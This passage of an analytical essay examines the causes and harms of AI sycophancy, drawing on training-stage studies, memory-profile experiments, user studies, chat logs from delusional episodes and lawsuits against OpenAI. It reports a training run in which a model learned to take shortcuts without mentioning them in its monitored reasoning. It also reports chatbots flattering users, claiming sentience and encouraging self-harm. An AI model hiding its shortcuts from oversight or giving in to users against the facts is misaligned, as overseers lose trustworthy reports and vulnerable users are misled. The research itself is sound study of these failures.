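Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a reward fault whose effect is better isolated. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, so the model could lose points for mentioning a shortcut. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that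 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. OpenAI published no such comparison for the goblins. But Google's evidence stops at the third link. The affected run was small and, in Google's words, "not part of any production model", so no user encountered the behaviour.

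## Other causes of the same behaviour

An assistant is unlikely to start talking about goblins unless something in its training encouraged it. Sycophancy has more possible sources. People flatter each other and avoid awkward corrections, and a language model could learn to do the same from their writing before a reward model has scored any of its answers. It could also learn this from the example answers used in fine-tuning, or do it only when the input includes information about the user.

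### What annotators chose

Most reward-based explanations start with annotators who favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three public datasets of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who compare models' answers on its site. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues also studied, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

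An AI grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share where it agreed less.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
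| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps were modest, and in two of the datasets the gap was larger for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

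The gaps look small partly because there are many ties. When one answer was more agreeable, annotators chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In a Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.36 points, and ideal training at β = 3 would almost triple the odds of an agreeable answer. A reward model could also learn that agreement scores well from cases where the user's claim is valid, and then reward agreement when the user is wrong. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it, because they trained no models on the data.

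Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, is the clearest sign of a problem. Its voters often judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy gets worse when the person who writes the prompt also picks the answer. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models wrote the answers. In Chatbot Arena the gap also grew with the harm that wrong agreement could do, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Reward models trained on different datasets could therefore have quite different errors.

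### User profiles and memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the model's input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that a particular fictional user might make. They then compared the models' answers with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user in the system prompt.

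A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different fictional user made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Conversations with a fictional user raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when a different user sent the final message.

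This kind of cause can't be found by examining a reward model. The profile changes the text the assistant receives, but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose the man with the lemon-delivery plan has a stored profile describing him as a bold entrepreneur who has just left a safe job. The assistant might praise his plan with the profile and criticize it without. If an auditor used the original reward model to score both answers to the question without the profile, the scores would be the same whether or not the product uses memory, and the auditor might find that the reward model correctly favours the criticism.

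The profile acts at the last of the five links, when the user meets the behaviour. The release checks in the fourth link can also miss its effect if the developer tests the assistant only on questions without a profile. Training still affects how strongly a model reacts to a profile; otherwise the 14 models would not differ so much. A reward model could have contributed to that sensitivity if some training prompts included profiles.

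The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. Fictional users express their preferences more clearly and consistently than real ones, and the researchers wrote the messages to be relevant to the profiles. They think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. One of the graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the models tested.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For about two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with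 no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
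| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history, though it contained less information about the student. The profile came with a system prompt telling the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. They did not test the instruction and the profile separately. If they are right, a company could reduce the problem by rewriting a few sentences of its system prompt.

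The increases are more worrying because the ten dilemmas had nothing to do with the students' conversations. Studying for a statistics exam, for example, has no bearing on whether a student treated a friend well. But 38 students and ten dilemmas are a small sample, and the AI grader agreed with the majority of human annotators only 81.5% of the time. Llama 4 Scout also responded to some histories with gibberish, so the researchers excluded 38% of the histories for that model.

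### Before preference training

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether sycophancy is present before preference training. That year, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreements arise partly because people use "sycophancy" for two different behaviours.

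They tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. For each question a model got right, they measured its lead, the log-odds of the correct answer over a particular wrong one. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured its push, the amount by which it reduced the lead. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 will therefore change the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 4, although the user influenced both equally.

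Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking but made the gaps between sources two to twenty times as large. Some of this influence may not be deference, because merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

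When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held with little confidence. The behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama, the fine-tuned version gave up correct answers most often, and preference training reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, another open family, the behaviour increased at every training stage.

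*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covered many more models, with 741 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from 30 lines of development. Huang and Cai described a moral situation, such as someone baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or said something neutral, and the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to reverse the verdict after the opposite opinion than after the neutral reply.

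In most model families, models already gave in and reversed their answers before any fine-tuning or preference training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the increase in reversals grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction-style text to late pretraining. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the increase stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. After the base model stage, the rate went up in some families and down in others, with a median change of 11 points.

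This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models hold firm in conversation. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues challenged correct factual answers that the models themselves had given, while Huang and Cai used moral verdicts that a model might never have chosen.

Huang and Cai also found that a model's average rate of giving in to pressure can hide a change in which questions it gives in on. They used checkpoints to predict which questions the released model would give in on, after accounting for answers that change without any pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. A model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. A released assistant's particular mistakes can therefore come from later training even if it is as sycophantic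 on average as its base model.

Yang and colleagues used three sycophancy tests to compare training stages in three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, where the average increase was 4.2 points. The fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and the two datasets had similar average levels of sycophancy on a measure based on the models' internal activity.

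The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages on one of the tests, where a model that ignored the user's opinions would score about 50%, not zero. OLMo 3 scored 71.6% as a base model, 79.6% after fine-tuning and 93.5% at release, so pretraining and fine-tuning account for only about two-thirds of the final excess over 50%. Most of the rest appeared after preference training, in a last round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check.

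Two further problems make it hard to use this study to rule out reward models as a cause. First, all three families used methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Second, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. An error in a reward model could have made one company's assistant sycophantic, and training on that assistant's answers could then have made another company's model sycophantic too. This would be like the recycling of goblin answers at OpenAI, except that the second company would have no record of the original reward.

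Pretraining and fine-tuning mainly affect the second of the five links, by determining how often the policy produces sycophantic answers before reinforcement learning begins. If such answers are already common and later training doesn't change that, they can reach users even if no reward was faulty.

### Comparisons that look harmless

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the comparisons do not favour it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization.

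No obvious cause was found in the comparisons. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and none showed the assistant wrongly backing down. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Someone who checked the data for sycophancy would have expected training to reduce it.

The cause seems to lie in who wrote the answers. For half of the data, the developers always labelled an answer from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to back down under pressure. Direct preference optimization learns from the difference between the two sets of answers, and the reward that best explains the labels is

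r(y) = log(p_large(y) / p_small(y))

where each p is the probability that the model in question would write answer y. Training on this reward makes the policy more like the large model in every respect, including ones that the comparisons never show directly. In 15 further runs with different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

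Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious comparisons without reducing the problem, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested the same stage of OLMo 3 and found that the rate at which the model dropped correct answers rose by only 3.3 percentage points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The higher starting rate doesn't explain the smaller rise, since the odds of dropping a correct answer rose by about 15% in their test and more than tripled in Blank and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, while Blank and colleagues asked for short answers to exam questions. Whether preference training looks like a major cause can therefore depend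 on the test.

### Training for warmth

Making an assistant friendlier may also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers without using a reward model.

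The warm models gave wrong answers more often on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points for plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user said they were sad. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks mostly stayed the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change.

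To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warm style was probably responsible. But the cause may not be warmth itself. The instructions for the warm rewriting, included in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact the same but also to validate the user's feelings. The models may have learned to validate in general, including when the user is wrong. Training on answers that are friendly but openly disagree would help to separate the effect of warmth from that of validation.

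Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the link between warmth and error. In human writing, kindness and frankness often conflict, so a model may learn that warm people don't contradict others. Alternatively, annotators may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. The experiment can't distinguish between these because all five models had already been trained as assistants. Repeating it on a base model would show whether pretraining alone is enough to produce the link.

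Warmth training could affect different links among the five, depending on when it happens. If it comes before reinforcement learning, it makes sycophantic answers more common when reinforcement learning starts, which affects the second link. If it comes last, it can undo the effects of a good reward, and only the release checks can stop the resulting model from reaching users.

Ibrahim and colleagues also put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models without training them. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. OpenAI's launch instructions for GPT-4o, which one of its employees blamed for some of the model's behaviour, could have worked similarly. Like a memory profile, a system prompt acts after training and does not change the reward model.

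### Two causes at once

These causes can act together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Suppose an assistant favours criticising the lemon-delivery plan over praising it by 5 points of log-odds, and that a biased reward in training and a memory profile would each reduce this lead by 3 points. The table shows how often the assistant would praise the plan.

| | No memory profile | Memory profile |
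|---|---|---|
| Unbiased reward | 0.7% | 12% |
| Biased reward | 12% | 73% |

Criticism keeps a 2-point lead over praise when only one cause is present, so the user will usually get criticism. When both are present, praise leads by 1 point and becomes the usual answer.

Suppose also that users start to complain only when more than half of the answers are sycophantic. Retraining the assistant with an unbiased reward would cut praise from 73% to 12% and stop the complaints, and so would turning off memory instead. One team could report that the reward caused the problem and another that memory did, each with a successful repair as evidence. Each repair removes 61 points, so the two reductions add up to more than the original 73. A team that tested the biased reward and memory separately before release would have seen each increase praise by only 11 points.

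The reward's contribution is therefore 11 points without memory and 61 points with it, so no single figure describes it. Measuring this requires testing all four combinations of reward and memory. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed the use of both feedback and memory, but the company has published none of the figures needed for a table like this one.

Causes can also overlap rather than reinforce each other. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. When a long conversation with the same fictional user came between the profile and the message, the two together raised it by only 3.53 points, of which the profile added 1.82. Removing that conversation would have increased inappropriate agreement, even though the conversation alone also raised it.

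### Why reward still matters

The reward can still be a cause of sycophancy that began in pretraining or fine-tuning, because it affects how common the sycophancy becomes afterwards. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, earlier training sets how often the model is sycophantic at the start, and the reward gap determines whether a little optimization raises or lowers that rate.

Suppose fine-tuning leaves an assistant praising bad plans in 40% of its answers. Ideal training at β = 3 would raise this to 93% if praise earned one point more reward than criticism, leave it at 40% if both earned the same, and cut it to 3% if criticism earned one point more. In all three cases the habit came from fine-tuning, but users would encounter it at very different rates.

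Blank and colleagues produced a similar contrast with real training. When they swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's answers, OLMo 3's rate of backing down fell from 12% to 0.6%. No developer would want to train on the worse answers, but the result shows that preference training can almost eliminate a habit the model already had. Sharma and colleagues had made a similar argument about Claude 2, which was sycophantic before reinforcement learning started.

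If a reward counts as a cause whenever a better one would have removed the fault, it is a cause of nearly every fault an assistant has. It seems more useful to distinguish habits that the reward created or amplified from habits it failed to remove. The first kind calls for correcting the scores, while the second may only call for adding the right prompts to training.

Training can also correct behaviour only in the situations it covers. If none of the training prompts include a memory profile, the reward model never scores an answer written with one, and a reward that discourages flattery on questions without a profile may not help users who have memory switched on. Profiles had a small effect on Claude 4.6 Opus and no significant effect on GPT 5.1, which suggests that some developers have found a way to prevent this. Neither study can show whether they did it through the reward, the fine-tuning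 examples or something else.

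## Evidence that users were harmed

Sycophancy harms a user only if it changes what that person believes or does. Researchers can test this without knowing how an assistant became sycophantic. They give some people sycophantic answers and others candid ones, then compare the two groups.

### Experiments with advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions in the dispute. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with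 an AI model for eight turns.

Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
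| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After critical replies, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Whether the reply took the user's side affected both ratings, but a warm tone and the belief that a person had written the reply made no significant difference to either.

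Replies were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that sycophantic answers change people's judgement. It is less certain whether the change is a harm. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, and the results can't show whether sycophantic advice was worse than no advice. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and someone who was right may have had nothing to apologize for. The ratings also measure people's intentions just after one conversation, not what they later did.

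Ordinary assistants give answers like these. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The experiments only covered quarrels, so they don't show how much praise would sway someone deciding whether to put his savings into a lemon delivery business.

The same participants provided evidence that a reward signal can favour sycophancy, the first link in the chain. They rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. Rewarding a model for ratings like these would favour sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues write that optimizing for user satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models toward appeasement, but they trained no models, so their experiments cover only the first and last links in the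 chain.

### Chat logs from delusional episodes

Experiments that risk causing delusions or suicide would be unethical, so researchers study people who have already come to harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. Some had answered a survey asking for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them.

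A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as delusional thinking or a claim that the chatbot was sentient. In a test sample, its labels matched those of most human reviewers 77.9% of the time. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

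The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% (about seven messages). Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, 33% in some places and 17% in another.

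It also gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both use a broad definition that includes summarizing what the user has just said, which a good listener might also do, so they can't be compared with rates of agreement with false claims.

The larger problem is how the sample was selected. Everyone in the study had reported harm, directly or through family, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, the study can't show that sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. Nor can it establish cause and effect. For example, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may be more likely both to write such messages and to keep talking.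 Moore and colleagues say that they found correlations and that causal research is still needed.

GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, although the researchers couldn't tell which model nine of the participants had used. The GPT-5 conversations also contained sycophancy and delusions, so these problems weren't confined to GPT-4o.

### What the case counts can show

The New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project has gathered about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. These numbers shouldn't be added together because the same person could easily appear in several collections; the study by Moore and colleagues drew on both the Human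 Line Project and people who had spoken to journalists.

The counts show that some people had severe crises while using ChatGPT, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. Most people in such a crisis probably never contact a reporter or a support group, so the counts are probably too low. Some of those who do would have become ill anyway. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, then 100,000 of 500 million users would have one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few hundred reports are therefore compatible with a large effect or with none.

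Most of the cases involve GPT-4o, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so it would account for most cases even if every model were equally risky. To show that it was riskier, researchers would have to compare its share of crises with its share of conversations, ideally among similar users.

The Decoder also cites a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account is no better or worse as evidence than a single account of harm, but a support group for victims would be unlikely to collect it.

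OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He didn't say how many users were harmed or what in the model's training was responsible.

### Allegations and rulings

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT injured anyone.

In November 2025, lawyers asked California's courts to handle the growing number of suits against OpenAI together. Their request covered eight cases, five of which claimed wrongful death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the number of suits at 12, and The Decoder puts it at 13. By June 2026 there were at least 18 related cases, according to lawyers quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), and private plaintiffs filed more in October.

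Like Florida and the eight states, Oregon has sued OpenAI. It filed on 17 November and is seeking at least $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). California also sued in November, but over an OpenAI system that broke into another company's servers, so its suit doesn't count as a case about injured users.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety it did not deliver, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state could win on that charge without proving that sycophancy injured anyone.

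OpenAI disputes some of the claims and has answered others only in general terms. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that the company rejected accusations by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, arguing that he had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. It called the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian, "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing her mother's suit. In response to Florida, it said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care and that it had strengthened the model's responses in acute situations. It told the eight states that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

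The rulings so far are procedural. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an analysis written from the defence side, points out that coordinating the cases implies nothing about their merits, and that OpenAI can still contest duty, injury and causation. A similar case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached those questions. Whether product liability law applies is also in dispute. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, and product liability law traditionally covers only products.

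One federal ruling touches on causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the two estates brought separate suits. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let Soelberg's estate continue its suit while the other proceeds in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes Seeborg distinguishing between whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams' death and whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. Both questions concern the model's behaviour toward a user, not which part of training produced that behaviour.

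### The dates

The sycophantic update was live only from 24 April 2025 to about 29 April. It could have harmed only people who used ChatGPT during those days, and the best-known cases fit that period poorly.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon's complaint dates Raine's death to April 2025. The family's complaint gives the date as 11 April. The other dates come from Tech Justice Law, which represents several plaintiffs, and from Legal Newsline.

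| Case | Date of death | Relation to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 13 days before it began |
| Amaurie Lacey | 2 June 2025 | About five weeks after its withdrawal |
| Alice Carrier | 2 July 2025 | About nine weeks after its withdrawal |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams | August 2025 | At least three months after its withdrawal |

The update can't have contributed to Raine's death. It could have affected the others only if a few days of use had lasting consequences, and the allegations mostly concern longer periods. Carrier had used ChatGPT since November 2023. Allan Brooks, who says the chatbot convinced him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days, according to Tech Justice Law. That episode lasted about four times as long as the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders at OpenAI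 were receiving puzzling emails from users in March, before the update existed.

These dates don't rule out harm from user feedback in other updates. According to the Carrier complaint, OpenAI released further updates to GPT-4o in May, June and July. User feedback might have made those versions more sycophantic too, but OpenAI has published no evidence either way.

The complaint allows a rough comparison within one person's history. Tech Justice Law alleges that when Carrier mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024, ChatGPT told her to contact people she trusted or a crisis line. In July 2025, it allegedly suggested a crisis line again, but when she objected, it agreed with her criticisms and stopped pressing the point. Her mother's lawyers chose the excerpts, but if these are representative, the later answer is a clear example of giving way when the user needed resistance. By then, however,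 Carrier was using a newer model, ChatGPT had a memory of her past conversations, and her own messages were different. Any of the rival causes of sycophancy could have contributed, and in the complaint the lawyers blame the memory feature as well as sycophancy.

### Legal cause and the training trace

Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT don't have to explain how GPT-4o acquired its alleged defects, just as a driver injured when a car's brakes failed can prove the brakes were defective without knowing which machine in the factory made the bad part. Under California law, as the Carrier complaint describes it, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The complaint alleges that the defects were a "substantial factor" in Carrier's death.

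The complaint alleges three problems: conflicting instructions that kept the system from recognizing suicide planning, the lack of an automatic way to end dangerous conversations, and features meant to maximize engagement. A jury could find OpenAI liable for the second without deciding anything about sycophancy. The complaint also cites a California statute that stops developers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the product caused the harm.

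Some filings discuss training, but only in broad terms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says that ChatGPT's training initially included reinforcement learning from human trainers, and that OpenAI also uses conversations with users to make the model better at imitating people. Those passages are about how ChatGPT became so lifelike and how much personal data OpenAI collects, and they don't claim that a reward signal favoured agreement. The Carrier complaint's list of defects doesn't include a reward signal either. No ruling so far seems to address whether training on user feedback made the model sycophantic.

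Evidence about training could still matter in court. Sycophancy tests on a version trained without the thumbs signal could help a plaintiff argue that a safer design was feasible. Records of what OpenAI knew about its reward signals could also be relevant to negligence. Even with this evidence, the plaintiff would have to show that a different model would have prevented the injury.

The goblin habit is the reverse case. OpenAI traced it to a reward signal in some detail, and nobody seems to have been hurt.

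To show that a reward signal led to one person's injury, an investigator would need to know what the assistant would have written without the signal and what the person would have done after reading that instead. Even a perfect ablation can establish only the first, and only as a probability. If an ablation showed that a signal had raised the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 40%, about one in four sycophantic answers would be due to the signal, so a user who received one would probably have received one anyway. The signal would have to more than double the rate to be the more likely explanation for any single sycophantic answer. Someone who talks to an assistant for months reads thousands of answers, and some of them would almost certainly have been different without the signal, but that doesn't show that those answers led to the injury.

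For milder harms, a company could study the whole chain from reward model to harm in one experiment. Meta has randomly assigned users to assistants trained with different weights on a reward model, and Cheng and colleagues have shown how to measure whether advice makes people less willing to apologize. Combining these methods would let a company vary the reward, count the sycophantic answers and ask users about their decisions some weeks later. No company appears to have published such a study.
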